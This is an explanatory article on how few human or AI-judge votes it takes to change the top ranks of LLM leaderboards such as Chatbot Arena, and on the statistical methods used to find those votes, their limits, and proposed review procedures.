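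The top-ranked model on a real leaderboard is seldom the underdog, so its wins rarely have residuals much above 0.5. Its closest rival may have lost to a few far weaker models, and those losses can have residuals of 0.9 or more. Removing those losses can therefore be the quickest way to replace the leader. The effect of removing a vote also depends on the term (XᵀVX)⁻¹xₜ, which tends to be larger when the models in the battle have few votes, because each vote is then a larger share of the evidence about their strengths.

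Huang and colleagues print the influence formula with an extra factor, pₜ(1 − pₜ), and cite Pregibon's *Logistic Regression Diagnostics* (1981), a paper on finding observations with unusual effects on this kind of fit. The factor doesn't belong there, because it arises neither in the derivation above nor from applying Broderick and colleagues' general formula to the Bradley–Terry model. Including it would change which votes look important. The upset would get a value of 0.9 × 0.09 = 0.081 and the loss in an even match 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125, so the less surprising result would seem more influential. A program that used the printed formula could pick the wrong votes and miss a small set that reverses the ranking. It could not report a false reversal, because the test ends by recalculating the ranking exactly.

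### The algorithm

The test first turns a question about *k* models into questions about pairs. Which models are in the top *k* changes if and only if a model outside it overtakes a model inside it. The test therefore only needs to find one pair, with A inside the top *k* and B outside, where removing a few votes can put B ahead of A.

With M models there are k(M − k) such pairs. For the top five of Arena's 427 models, that makes 2,110. Most of them involve gaps of hundreds of points, so the search begins with the closest pair:

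1. Fit the Bradley–Terry model to all N votes and list the top *k*.
2. Take the pair with the smallest gap between a model inside the top *k* and one outside it.
3. Calculate every vote's influence on that gap, including votes in which neither model took part.
4. Select the αN votes (rounded down) whose removal should shrink the gap most, and add up their predicted effects.
5. If the total is large enough to reverse the order, remove those votes and refit the model to the rest.
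6. If the new fit does reverse the order, report the pair and the removed votes, and stop. Otherwise return to step 2 with the next closest pair.

The analyst can also look for the smallest set, instead of testing a fixed α, by going down the sorted list until the predicted effects add up to more than the gap. If the fit enters each vote twice to handle ties, removing a vote means deleting both copies.

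Votes between two other models can affect the gap between A and B by changing the estimated strength of opponents that A or B has faced, so step 3 covers every vote. Covering them all takes little computation because each xₜ has only two nonzero entries. The computer solves once for the vector u = (XᵀVX)⁻¹(e_A − e_B), where e_A has a 1 for model A and zeros elsewhere, and e_B is defined the same way for B. The influence of a vote between models *i* and *j* is (uᵢ − uⱼ)(yₜ − pₜ).

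Huang and colleagues ran the tests for the top one and the top five on about 50,000 Arena votes in under three minutes, using a laptop with an Apple M1 Pro processor. They give the cost as

O(Analysis + N log(αN) + NP² + P³)

where Analysis is the cost of the first fit and P is the number of models. The second term is for finding the most influential votes, and the last two are for building and inverting XᵀVX. None of the terms depends on the number of possible sets.

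### What a refit can prove

Influence scores are approximations, but they are used only to choose which votes to remove. Step 5 then recalculates the ranking exactly without those votes, so an error in the scores can't produce a false alarm. If the order changes, the ranking was not robust, and anyone with the data can confirm this by repeating the calculation. In all nine datasets that Huang and colleagues tested, from AI leaderboards and professional sports, removing the votes chosen this way changed first place.

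The proof doesn't show that the removed votes were mistaken or that the new order is more accurate. It also doesn't show that the set is the smallest possible or the only one of its size, since any vote in it could be swapped for another with the same two models and the same outcome. Broderick and colleagues advise researchers to keep results that fail the test, but to treat them as less likely to hold for somewhat different populations.

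If the algorithm finds no set of votes that would reverse the ranking, the ranking may be robust, or the algorithm may have missed such a set. It can miss one because the predicted total is too small. Suppose A had won 93 of its 100 battles with C, so that it led B by 86 points, and the limit is five removals. The five most influential votes are again losses by B. The scores predict that removing them will raise B by 79 points, which is not enough. But each removal leaves B with fewer losses, so the next removal has a larger effect, and the actual gain is 105 points. If the program refits only when the scores predict a reversal, it will miss this one. Huang and colleagues' code has an option to refit for every pair, which avoids the problem but takes more computation.

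*Masking* is harder to fix because it can make the algorithm choose the wrong votes. It happens when several observations have a large effect together, but each seems unimportant alone because removing it leaves the others to keep the result nearly the same. Huang, Burt and colleagues (2024), in *Approximations to worst-case data dropping*, demonstrated this for linear regression, which fits a straight line to data. They simulated 1,000 points with a downward trend and added ten points far to the right that tilted the fitted line upward. Without those ten, the slope was −0.99. When the influence method chose ten points to remove, it picked only eight of the added points and two from the main group, so even refitting the line without them gave a positive slope of 0.28.

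The same thing happened with real data. In measurements of cells from mouse brains, the influence method removed 656 observations, and the slope was still 0.355. A method that removed observations one at a time reversed the slope after removing 172.

These experiments don't show how common masking is on leaderboards. A single vote can't lie extremely far from all the others, as a point in linear regression can, because its row in X always consists of one +1, one −1 and zeros. Groups of votes could still mask one another, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their test may miss rankings that aren't robust.

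### Stepwise removal and the one-step Newton method

*Stepwise removal* deals with masking by removing the most influential vote, refitting the model, recalculating all the scores and repeating the process. Once the first few votes in a masked group are gone, the effect of the others becomes visible. In the simulation with ten distant points, this method found all ten.

The stepwise method is slower because it needs a refit after every removal, up to 57 per pair when the limit is 57 votes. It can also fail. Huang, Burt and colleagues placed one point a million units away from 1,000 others, which changed the slope from −1 to +1. The fitted line passed almost exactly through the distant point, so its residual and influence score were close to zero, and the stepwise method removed an ordinary point instead.

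The *one-step Newton method* corrects this kind of error by allowing for the information that is lost with the removed observation. It divides the influence score by 1 − hₜ, where hₜ is the vote's *leverage*, a measure of how strongly one result pulls the fit toward itself. For the type of model to which Bradley–Terry belongs, *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining* (2026) gives the leverage as

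hₜ = pₜ(1 − pₜ) xₜᵀ(XᵀVX)⁻¹xₜ

The corrected score is exact for a single removal in linear regression, so it identified the distant point at once, but it is only an approximation in the Bradley–Terry model. Each of B's 100 battles with C has a leverage of 1/100. The plain score for removing one of B's losses is 15.8 points, the corrected score is 16.0, and the exact change is 16.6. For a model with only ten votes, the leverage could be about 1/10, and the correction would add 11% to the plain score. The correction is therefore most useful for new models with few votes.

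Adding up corrected scores doesn't solve masking, because each score still describes removing one vote while all the others stay. In the simulation with ten distant points, the sum of corrected scores failed just as the plain method had. The only method that passed every test by Huang, Burt and colleagues calculates the exact effect of each single removal and refits after each step. They found that it failed only in artificial examples designed to defeat it.

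Huang and colleagues offer the Newton correction as an option but did not use stepwise removal on the leaderboards. They wanted to show that small decisive sets exist, and one confirmed set is enough to show that. A platform that wanted to advertise its ranking as robust would have more reason to use the stepwise method, but the method would not prove that the ranking is robust. Some algorithms can prove that no set below a certain size reverses a result, but the ones Huang, Burt and colleagues describe work only for linear regression.

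## What the vote-dropping tests found

Huang and colleagues ran the test on seven datasets from AI leaderboards and two from professional sports. The final version of their paper, from 2026, gives the number of votes or games whose removal changed first place in each:

| Dataset | Judges | Votes or games | Removed | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% |
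| NBA basketball | | 109,892 | 17 | 0.015% |
| Chatbot Arena | AI | 49,938 | 9 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena | Visitors | 29,845 | 28 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena | Visitors | 10,501 | 18 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | Visitors | 24,469 | 61 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | AI | 2,400 | 40 | 1.7% |
| ATP tennis | | 278 | 6 | 2.2% |
| MT-bench | Experts | 3,355 | 92 | 2.7% |

Vision Arena compares answers about images, Webdev Arena compares web pages that models build, and Search Arena compares models that can search the web. MT-bench's 58 human judges were mostly graduate students.

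On Chatbot Arena, the two votes decided between GPT-4-0125-preview and GPT-4-1106-preview, two versions of the same OpenAI model. (The paper names the 0125 version as the original leader. But both removed votes were losses for that version, and removing a loss can only raise a model's score, so it must have started in second place.)

The Arena datasets are old public releases. The Chatbot Arena dataset covers 64 models and has less than 1% as many votes as the November 2026 table, so the result doesn't show how many votes decide first place today. The influence formula gives a rough estimate that removing one win from a leader with 4,273 votes against evenly matched opponents lowers its score by about 0.08 points. Erasing a seven-point lead would then take about 86 removals, which is 2% of the leader's votes and about one in 100,000 of all votes in the table.

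An earlier version of the paper left out ties and reported nine removals from 39,716 votes on Chatbot Arena and 83 from 2,575 on MT-bench. The university's press release, MIT News' *Study* (February 2026), combines the newer figure for Chatbot Arena with the older one for MT-bench. The drop from nine votes to two suggests that the count depends heavily on how the analyst treats ties when two models are this close.

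### Comparing the datasets

Measured by the share of votes removed, the expert ranking on MT-bench looks almost 800 times as robust as the one on Chatbot Arena. Part of that difference arises because MT-bench spreads its votes over fewer models. One heavily compared model took part in 30% of MT-bench's votes, compared with 6% for its counterpart on Chatbot Arena. The number of votes removed equals about 9% of such a model's own votes on MT-bench and 0.06% on Chatbot Arena. By this measure, MT-bench is still about 160 times as robust.

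MT-bench's leader also had a clearer advantage. In the earlier analysis, which excluded ties, it won 63% of its direct battles with the second-ranked model, compared with 55% for Chatbot Arena's leader. Huang and colleagues suggest that expert judges and carefully written questions explain the difference, but the two datasets also contain different models, so the comparison can't separate these causes.

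The tennis result shows the opposite problem with percentages. The share is only six matches among ten players, but it sounds fairly robust when written as 2.2%.

In *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) repeated the test on seven of the nine datasets. They found the same counts for tennis, the expert votes on MT-bench and the AI-judged votes on Chatbot Arena. Their counts were higher for the other four: 5 for Chatbot Arena's human votes, 24 for the NBA, 50 for Vision Arena and 179 for Webdev Arena.

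The last of these is ten times the 18 that Huang and colleagues reported. Both teams refitted the ranking to confirm their results, so the smaller set is the better guide to how few removals are needed, provided that they treated the data and ties in the same way. Oyarhoseini and colleagues could also change Webdev Arena's leader by reversing just 12 votes, which suggests that their search missed smaller sets of removals. In an even battle, reversing a vote moves the gap twice as far as removing it, so about 24 removals should be enough. On Vision Arena and MT-bench, the number of removals was exactly twice the number of reversals.

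On Chatbot Arena, reversing three votes or adding nine also changed the leader. The order of the whole table was much harder to change. Oyarhoseini and colleagues removed 30 votes chosen to reorder all 64 models as much as possible, but only about six of the 2,016 pairs switched places. Removing votes at random switched almost none. A few votes can therefore change the order of closely ranked models, but they can't move a weak model to the top.

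Deleting a whole model had a larger effect. Removing the most influential model on Chatbot Arena, along with its 6.2% of the votes, changed the ranks of 28 other models, one of them by ten places. Arena's practice of retiring models from new battles is a milder change, as long as their old votes stay in the data.

### Human and AI judges

Huang and colleagues also counted how many removals it takes to change which models are in the top three, five, ten and twenty. The results for the two Chatbot Arena datasets were:

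| Group | Human votes | AI judge's votes |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1 | 2 | 9 |
| Top 3 | 29 | 24 |
| Top 5 | 3 | 9 |
| Top 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Top 20 | 1 | 2 |

Neither human nor AI judges consistently produced the more robust ranking. The ranking from human votes was easier to overturn for the top one, five and twenty models, and the ranking from the AI judge's votes for the top three. On MT-bench, the AI judge's ranking was less robust.

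These comparisons are weak evidence about which judges are more reliable. Each count depends mainly on the gap between the models just above and below the cutoff, and that gap can be small by chance under any judge. Changing the top three took 29 removals, but changing the top ten took only one, although the same visitors cast the votes. A fairer comparison would have people and an AI judge assess the same battles and use many cutoffs instead of five.

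### Close rivals and random removals

To see how much the result depended on the close race for first place, Huang and colleagues deleted every battle that involved GPT-4-1106-preview. They then had to remove 38 votes, instead of two, to change the leader. When they deleted the models in second through fifth place, they had to remove 63.

The paper describes the ranking as still remarkably sensitive at this point, since 63 votes are about 0.1% of the original 57,477. But the average model on Chatbot Arena took part in only about 1,800 battles, so 63 votes are about 3.5% of a typical model's battles. The lead is modest, but it doesn't depend on just a couple of votes.

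As a control, Huang and colleagues removed 1% of the votes at random and recalculated the ranking, repeating this 100 times for each dataset. The Chatbot Arena leader stayed first in 77 of the 100 trials, and in 97 when they removed only 0.1%. On each of the other eight datasets, the leader stayed first in all 100 trials when 1% of votes were removed.

They present this as evidence that worst-case and random removal are very different tests. The control can also be used to estimate how large Chatbot Arena's lead was. Removing a random fraction *f* of the votes typically moves a gap by

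√( f / (1 − f) ) standard errors

or about 0.10 standard errors for *f* = 1%. If the movements follow a bell curve, a lead that disappears in 23% of trials is only about 0.07 standard errors. The trials at 0.1% give a similar answer, about 0.06. Two equally good models would show a larger lead than this about 94% of the time, so the data contained practically no evidence about which version of GPT-4 people preferred.

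The perfect results on the other datasets are weak evidence of a reliable lead, because surviving the random removal of 1% of the votes is a very easy test to pass. A lead of 0.2 standard errors is also far too small to be significant, but it would disappear in only about 2% of the trials.

### What the test adds to a confidence interval

Huang and colleagues found that the pairs easiest to reverse tended to have the closest scores. This partly supports the objection that the vote-dropping test only rediscovers small gaps. A few votes will decide the order of two almost equal scores, and the confidence interval for the difference already shows that the order is uncertain.

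For very small counts, the objection follows from the mathematics. The squared influence scores of all votes add up to the squared standard error of the gap, so the *m* largest scores add up to at most √*m* standard errors. (Broderick and colleagues prove a slightly tighter limit.) If removing two votes reverses an order, the lead was at most about 1.4 standard errors, and if it takes three, at most about 1.7. Neither lead is significant at the 5% level, so whenever removing three or fewer votes reverses the order of two models, the ordinary 95% interval for their difference should already include zero. The only exceptions would be where the influence scores are poor approximations, such as for a model with very few votes.

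With larger counts, the two methods can disagree. Suppose Red beats Blue 50.5% of the time, a lead of 3.5 Arena points:

| Votes | 95% interval for Red's lead | Removals that put Blue first | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −18.1 to 25.0 | 11 | 1.1% |
| 10,000 | −3.3 to 10.3 | 101 | 1.0% |
| 100,000 | 1.3 to 5.6 | 1,001 | 1.0% |

Dropping about 1% of the votes can reverse the order whether there are 1,000 votes or 100,000, even though the lead is not significant with 1,000 and clearly significant with 100,000.

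This is a real difference, but a reader could work out the last column without running the test. A lead of 3.5 points means a win rate of 50.5%. With two models, reversing the order always requires dropping a share of the votes equal to the difference between their win rates, here one percentage point. The lead and its interval contain all the information. An indifference margin would also flag this lead as too small to matter.

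On a leaderboard with many models, the number of votes that must be removed to reverse a lead is harder to predict, because some votes have much more influence than others. Suppose a lead is three standard errors and 10,000 votes affect it. If all those votes have equal influence, a reversal takes about 300 removals. If a few votes have nearly all the influence, it could take as few as nine. The score and its interval are the same in both cases, so influence scores are needed to distinguish them.

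Broderick and colleagues found such cases in economics. In an Oregon study of Medicaid, the US public health insurance program, removing less than 1% of the sample could reverse the sign of some estimated effects on health, even though ordinary tests made the effects look very precise. Other results they examined held even when 5% or 10% of the data was removed.

Huang and colleagues give two replies to the objection. The first is that the methods measure different things, one sampling error and the other dependence on a few of the existing votes. The 100,000-vote example supports this reply, because sampling error is no longer a plausible explanation for Red's lead, but a slight change in the mix of voters could still erase it.

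The second argument is that standard intervals assume independent votes, while the test does not. If one visitor had cast all 18 of the decisive votes on Webdev Arena, a standard interval would still treat them as independent, but removing them would have the same effect whoever cast them. Although the calculation doesn't require independence, a claim about future users still requires an assumption about how much they will differ from past voters. If the data identify the voters, a clustered standard error accounts for repeat voting more directly.

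In the press release, Broderick said that if two or three votes out of tens of thousands decide first place, one can't assume that the top model will consistently outperform the others. That is right, but a robust ranking wouldn't justify the assumption either, because a seven-point lead means a win rate of 51% no matter how many votes it would take to reverse it.

The vote-dropping test also has no built-in standard for what counts as too much influence. Konrad and Kuschnig (2025), in *Testing Most Influential Sets*, note that researchers had no formal way to tell excessive influence from what random sampling would normally produce. They developed a test for this in linear least squares, the standard method of fitting a line to data, but it doesn't apply directly to the Bradley–Terry model.

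A leaderboard's operators could get a similar benchmark by simulating many sets of votes from the fitted scores, using the same pairings as the real data, and running the vote-dropping test on each set. If changing the real ranking took about as many removals as changing the simulated ones, its sensitivity would just reflect a small gap in scores. If it took far fewer, some of the real votes would have unusual influence and deserve a closer look.

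The objection is correct for Chatbot Arena's two votes, because a confidence interval would have shown that the leaders were tied. The test is more useful when a lead is statistically significant, since an interval can't show whether that lead depends on a small group of votes.

### Rankings based on intervals

Huang and colleagues also applied the test to Arena's older ranking rule, under which models with overlapping intervals can share first place. They removed influential votes, recalculated the bootstrap intervals and checked whether any model had joined or left the group in first place:

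| Dataset | Removals to change the leader by score | Removals to change who shares first place |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 2 | 29 |
| Chatbot Arena, AI judge | 9 | 75 |
| Vision Arena | 28 | 125 |
| Webdev Arena | 18 | 160 |
| Search Arena | 61 | 25 |
| MT-bench, experts | 92 | 92 |
| MT-bench, AI judge | 40 | 40 |

(The paper gives the last interval-based result as 4% of the votes, but 40 out of 2,400 is 1.7%.)

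They conclude that the sensitivity isn't a result of ignoring statistical uncertainty. The experiment supports a weaker claim, because a change in who shares first place is often minor. On Chatbot Arena, Vision Arena and Search Arena, the removals brought another model into shared first place. A model whose interval falls just short of overlapping the leader's can join it after a tiny change in the evidence. This also explains how Search Arena could need only 25 removals to bring in another model under the interval rule, but 61 to put a different model ahead on score.

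Oyarhoseini and colleagues set a harder target. For two neighboring models on each leaderboard, they looked for removals that would put the lower model's whole interval above the higher model's. For 22nd and 23rd place on Chatbot Arena, 2 removals reversed the order and 19 separated the intervals. For 12th and 13th place on Webdev Arena, reversing the order took 3 removals and separating the intervals took 342. In the tennis data, they found no set of removals that met the target within their limit of 5% of the matches.

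They report that the stricter target took 13 times as many changes on average. This matches their results for reversed votes, but the increase for removed votes varied much more, from about five times on MT-bench to 114 times on Webdev Arena. Even when the intervals no longer overlap, the new order isn't statistically significant in the usual sense, because the intervals are valid for votes drawn at random, and here someone deliberately removed votes that favored the other model.

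### Careless votes

Whether a ranking that depends on 20 or 60 votes is a practical concern depends partly on how many unreliable votes the data contain. Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, studied visitors who vote without caring about the result. Using the same Chatbot Arena dataset, they replaced some of the votes with random ones and recorded the ranks of three arbitrarily chosen models:

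| Model | Original rank | 1% random votes | 5% random votes | 10% random votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 21 | 21 | 20 | 21 |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 39 | 39 | 41 | 34 |
| Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.2 | 36 | 38 | 38 | 41 |

With 10% random votes, two of the three models moved five places, one up and one down. Llama-2-13b-chat fell two places at 5% but rose above its original rank at 10%, which suggests that chance caused much of the movement.

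Random votes also pull every win rate toward 50%. If 10% of votes are random, a true win rate of 55% becomes 54.5%, and a lead of 35 Arena points shrinks to about 31. This happens to all models, so it does little to change their order, and the changes in rank come mostly from the added noise. By a rough calculation, replacing 10% of the votes moves a model's score by about 0.4 standard errors, well within its confidence interval. The three models together appeared in less than 10% of the battles and ranked in the middle of the table, where a small change in score can move a model past several others.

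Zhao and colleagues assumed the 10% figure because they had no way to estimate how many of Arena's votes are careless. They also treated the original dataset as free of careless votes. Deliberate votes for a chosen model had a more consistent effect than careless ones in their experiments. When deliberate votes made up 10% of the total, each of the three models rose by at least four places.

Careless votes distort results most when one model is much stronger than the other. Suppose the stronger model wins 90% of the time among careful voters. If 10% of voters choose at random, the share of upsets rises from 10% to 14%, and more than a third of all upsets come from careless voters. Upsets also have the largest influence scores, so the vote-dropping test is especially likely to remove careless votes for the weaker model.

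## Inspecting the votes that decide a ranking

For each dataset in the vote-dropping test, Huang and colleagues list the row numbers of the votes or games whose removal changed which model ranked first, so anyone can look them up in the public data. They examined the prompts and answers behind the two votes that decided first place on Chatbot Arena, and suggested that such votes may be "outlier" preferences that the average user wouldn't share. Both votes do look odd, but that doesn't show that either voter made a mistake.

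### The two votes

In both battles, GPT-4-0125-preview lost to a much weaker model. One visitor asked how to make Python classes that can be installed with pip, Python's package installer. The opponent was Vicuna-13B, which had led the platform's first table in 2023 but now ranked 22nd, according to the paper. GPT-4's answer covered writing a class, arranging the folders, building the package and publishing it online. The visitor preferred Vicuna's answer, which was much shorter, contained no example of a class and broke off mid-word.

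The other visitor, a computer science student, wanted creative and challenging C++ projects for a CV. GPT-4 suggested ten, including a memory allocator, a compiler and a game built with Unreal Engine. StripedHyena-Nous-7B, ranked 45th, also listed ten projects, including a chatbot, a fraud detector and a recommendation system, but never mentioned C++. The visitor preferred StripedHyena's list.

Huang and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-5.1 to summarize and compare the answers in each pair, and to rate how easily a user could tell them apart, from 1 ("very similar") to 5 ("one response clearly better"). The ratings were 4.5 and 5, and the comments favored GPT-4's answer both times.

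This is weak evidence that the voters made a mistake. GPT-5.1 rated only these two pairs, with no others for comparison. If it would favor GPT-4 over Vicuna in almost any battle, its preference here is no evidence about this vote. Huang and colleagues say the disagreement makes sense because both votes went to a much lower-scoring model. GPT-4's answer was also Response A both times, and AI judges can favor an answer because of its position. The scale also mixes two questions, since two answers can be easy to tell apart and still be equally useful.

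The Python vote has a plausible explanation. Vicuna's answer included the command "pip install .", which installs a package from a folder on the user's own computer. GPT-4's only install command was for a package the user had already published online. A visitor who only wanted to use their own classes might have found Vicuna's short answer more helpful. Vicuna's setup file doesn't list the package's code, so the command might not have worked properly, but someone who voted before trying it wouldn't have known. The C++ vote is harder to explain, although the student did ask for creative ideas.

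Upsets are also normal, even when nobody makes a mistake. If the stronger model wins 90% of its battles among careful voters, it still loses 10%. In the earlier example where one voter in ten chose at random, careful voters still cast almost two thirds of the votes for the weaker model. Broderick told MIT News that many influential votes may result from user error, such as a misclick or a lapse of attention, but that nobody can know what a voter was thinking.

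In an earlier version of their paper, Huang and colleagues read five other influential votes, all wins for Qwen1.5-72B-chat over GPT-4-1106-preview. Removing these votes pushed Qwen out of the top five, but they found the two models' answers similar in content and style. One example also appears in conference slides by Huang, Shen and colleagues, *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top LLM Rankings*. A visitor asked what kind of ambiguity exists when a legal description of a property seems clear until one arrives at the site. Both models answered "latent ambiguity", so a vote for either is reasonable. The full prompt also asked for eight sentences with no wording typical of AI, and the visitor may have chosen the answer that followed those instructions better.

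### Which version of GPT-4 led

Huang and colleagues name GPT-4-0125-preview as the original leader, but removing two of its losses can't have moved it out of first place. In a Bradley–Terry fit, each model's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. Deleting a loss leaves the actual number unchanged but lowers the predicted one, since the model had some chance of winning that battle. The model's score therefore has to rise until the two numbers match again, and no other model's score can rise by more.

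The 1106 version must therefore have led originally. An appendix to the paper also lists GPT-4-1106-preview first in its top five. The error may come from the earlier version of the paper, which excluded ties and had the 0125 version in the lead. The two models were so close that the treatment of ties could have decided which came first. The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* repeated the impossible order.

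### Which models the removed votes involve

The appendix also describes the votes behind the other changes in Chatbot Arena's human-voted ranking:

| Group that changed | Removed votes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1 | 2 losses by GPT-4-0125-preview | It rose above GPT-4-1106-preview |
| Top 3 | 29 losses by a Mistral model | It rose above GPT-4-0314 |
| Top 5 | 3 wins by Qwen1.5-72B-chat over GPT-4-1106-preview | It fell below Mistral-medium |
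| Top 10 | 1 win by Gemini Pro over Mixtral-8x7B | It fell below Mixtral-8x7B |
| Top 20 | 1 loss by Nous-Hermes-2-Mixtral to Vicuna-13B | It rose above GPT-3.5-turbo-0314 |

(The paper identifies the Mistral model in the second row as Mistral-7B-instruct-v0.2, in sixth place. It also puts Mistral-medium sixth, and Zhao and colleagues ranked the 7B model 36th on the same dataset, so the row probably refers to Mistral-medium.)

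Every removed vote involved at least one of the two models that changed places. This was also true for the ranking based on the AI judge's votes. Within each set, all the removed votes were wins for the model that fell or losses for the model that rose. Huang and colleagues found no case in which removing a few votes between other models was enough to make two models change places, although earlier research had shown that *adding* rigged votes between other models can change a target model's rank.

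This pattern follows largely from the way the model calculates influence and shows little about the voters. Suppose all the AI models were evenly matched and every pair had met equally often. A vote between two other models would then have no effect on the gap between A and B, while a vote between A and B would have twice the effect of a vote between one of them and a third model. Real data are less balanced, so votes between other models do have some influence, but seldom enough to be among the first the test removes.

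### Why the list is not unique

Because the ranking does not depend on the text of the prompts and answers, many different sets of votes can be equally decisive, and the program chooses among them arbitrarily. If GPT-4-0125-preview had lost to Vicuna-13B three times and to StripedHyena twice, at least six pairs of votes would have the same effect. If Qwen had beaten GPT-4-1106-preview 20 times, there would be 1,140 ways to choose three of those wins.

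The vote on the Python question was therefore influential only because it was a loss to Vicuna. Any other loss to Vicuna would have had the same effect, including any where Vicuna's answer was plainly better. An analyst who reads only the listed votes could be misled about the evidence behind the ranking. It is safer to read all the interchangeable votes, or a random sample if there are too many. The list also depends on the search method, since Oyarhoseini and colleagues removed five votes from the same dataset to change its leader.

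Even without the text, a list can reveal problems in the data. Of the 17 rows that Huang and colleagues removed from the NBA dataset, 14 form seven pairs of neighbors, such as rows 18,818 and 18,819, as one would expect if the file records each game twice, once for each team. In that case, the 17 rows describe only ten games. An analyst can check the file to confirm a duplicate, but confirming that a vote was careless would require knowing what the voter was thinking.

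### The bias from deleting influential votes

Deleting the suspicious votes and publishing the new ranking would not make the ranking more accurate. The test selects votes for their effect on the ranking, and deleting votes for that reason can reverse any close result. Red led Blue by 520 votes to 480, and removing 41 of Red's votes put Blue ahead by 480 to 479. If the platform ran the test again on the remaining votes, it would find two of Blue's votes whose removal would put Red back in front.

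Deleting only votes that really are careless can still bias a ranking if the platform looks for them only among the votes against one model. Suppose models A and B are equally good, and 10 of their 100 votes are careless, five for each model. These cancel out, leaving a 50–50 tie. If reviewers examine only the votes against A and correctly remove the five careless ones, A leads by 50 to 45, or 18 Arena points. That is more than twice the gap between first and second place in November 2026, and collecting more votes and reviewing them the same way wouldn't reduce it.

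Broderick and colleagues found that this sensitivity can arise even without gross outliers. In a study of cash payments to poor families in Mexico, trimming outliers didn't necessarily make the results less sensitive. A platform could therefore remove every careless vote and still have a ranking that depends on a handful of honest ones.

### A procedure for reviewing votes

Influence is a good reason to review a vote, but the decision to remove it should follow rules that the platform set beforehand and applies to every model. Huang and colleagues did not focus on remedies. The following procedure is a proposal based on the problems above, not a tested method:

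1. Before running the test, publish rules for what makes a vote invalid. Examples are a duplicate record, an answer that a technical fault cut short, and an answer that gives away which model wrote it.
2. For each close pair of models, list the most influential votes in favor of each model. Add the interchangeable votes, or a random sample of them.
3. Draw a control sample at random from less influential votes whose outcomes were about equally surprising.
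4. Mix the two samples and have several reviewers choose the better answer in each battle or call a tie. Hide the models' names, the original vote and the sample it came from, and randomize the order of the answers.
5. Compare how often the reviewers disagree with the original votes in the two samples.
6. Apply the rules from step 1 to the whole dataset. Keep votes that break no rule, even if the reviewers disagree with them.
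7. Publish the ranking with all votes and the ranking without the invalid ones. State how many votes for and against each model the platform removed.

Comparing influential votes with a control sample helps avoid mistaking ordinary disagreement for error. If reviewers disagree with 33 of 60 influential votes and 27 of 60 control votes, the difference is ten percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about 18 points, so it could easily be due to chance. A review of two votes, like the one with GPT-5.1, is far too small, because reviewers who normally disagree with 45% of such upsets will disagree with both about 20% of the time.

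The control votes need to be about as surprising as the influential votes, many of which are upsets. A random sample of the whole dataset would consist mostly of expected results, which reviewers would probably agree with more often, and the influential votes would look worse for that reason alone. An AI judge could do some of the reviewing if it sees each pair of responses in both orders, but it needs the same control sample as human reviewers.

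The Python vote shows why the rules have to cover the whole dataset. Vicuna won that vote with an answer that broke off in the middle of a word, so a rule against cut-off answers might exclude it. The same rule would also exclude battles that Vicuna lost because its answer broke off, so applying it to the whole dataset could raise or lower Vicuna's score. If the rule covered only the influential votes, it would remove one of Vicuna's wins and leave those losses in place.

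Step 6 keeps votes that the reviewers disagree with because this kind of leaderboard is meant to measure what its visitors prefer. Replacing their choices with the reviewers' would change the target population. The researchers suggested to MIT News that platforms could have human mediators assess the responses. Mediators could help find faulty records, but if they saw only the votes that hurt a leading model, they would introduce the same one-sided bias as in the example of A and B. A confidence rating from the voter would be more direct evidence of doubt than a mediator's later guess.

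People can also vote deliberately to promote or demote a model, which is a separate threat. Platforms can reduce it by screening all votes for automated traffic, unusually heavy voting and accounts that almost always favor the same model.

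## Collecting more informative feedback

Reviewing old votes can uncover faulty records, but it can't show how strongly a visitor preferred an answer. Huang and colleagues therefore recommend that platforms collect prompts that bring out differences between models, more careful judgments, and confidence ratings as well as choices. Other researchers have looked for extra information in ties, AI judges and the choice of which models to compare next.

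### Asking voters how sure they are

Huang and colleagues suggest using a voter's confidence as a weight. If vote *t* has weight cₜ, the fit maximizes

Σ cₜ [ yₜ log pₜ + (1 − yₜ) log(1 − pₜ) ]

so a vote with weight 3 moves the scores as much as three votes with weight 1. Suppose half of the 1,000 people who compared Red and Blue say they are sure and get weight 3, while the rest get weight 1. Red has 52% of the votes overall, but its lead depends on how the sure voters voted:

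| Red's share among sure voters | Red's share among unsure voters | Red's lead | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| No weights | No weights | 13.9 | 21.6 |
| 54% | 50% | 20.9 | 24.1 |
| 52% | 52% | 13.9 | 24.1 |
| 50% | 54% | 7.0 | 24.1 |

In the second row, sure voters see a difference that unsure voters miss. The lead grows from 1.3 to 1.7 standard errors, as much as it would with 80% more votes. In the third row, confidence is unrelated to the choice, so the weights only add noise. The margin of error widens as much as if the platform had discarded 200 of the 1,000 votes. In the last row, the weights favor the less discerning voters and understate Red's lead.

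The margins come from the sandwich formula, with each weight squared in B. Treating a weight of 3 as three separate votes would give a margin of 15.2 points, which is much too narrow.

Weights also change what the score measures. If Blue's voters had an average weight of 2.4 and Red's an average of 2.0, Blue would lead by 18 points even though most people chose Red. The lead could fairly reflect how strongly people feel, or Blue's voters could just be more self-assured. Anyone trying to promote a model would also always claim to be sure, to give their votes more weight.

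Huang and colleagues cite a study of street noise for this idea. In *Eliciting Confidence for Improving Crowdsourced Audio Annotations*, Méndez Méndez, Cartwright and colleagues (2022) recruited 300 people through an online marketplace for small tasks. Each person listened to 20 ten-second recordings and judged whether each one contained a jackhammer, which is easy to confuse with a drill or an idling engine. A randomly chosen third answered only yes or no. Another third also rated their confidence from 50% to 100%. The rest repeatedly chose between a bonus for a correct answer and a lottery with a stated chance of paying the same bonus. Someone who bets on their own answer over a 60% lottery but not over a 70% one is presumably between 60% and 70% sure.

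The yes-or-no answers were significantly more accurate in both groups that gave their confidence. This improvement didn't come from weighting. Méndez Méndez and colleagues suggest that the extra step made people pay more attention. Participants could also change their answers during that step, but the study didn't record whether they did. Averaging several people's stated probabilities also gave better results than averaging their yes-or-no answers.

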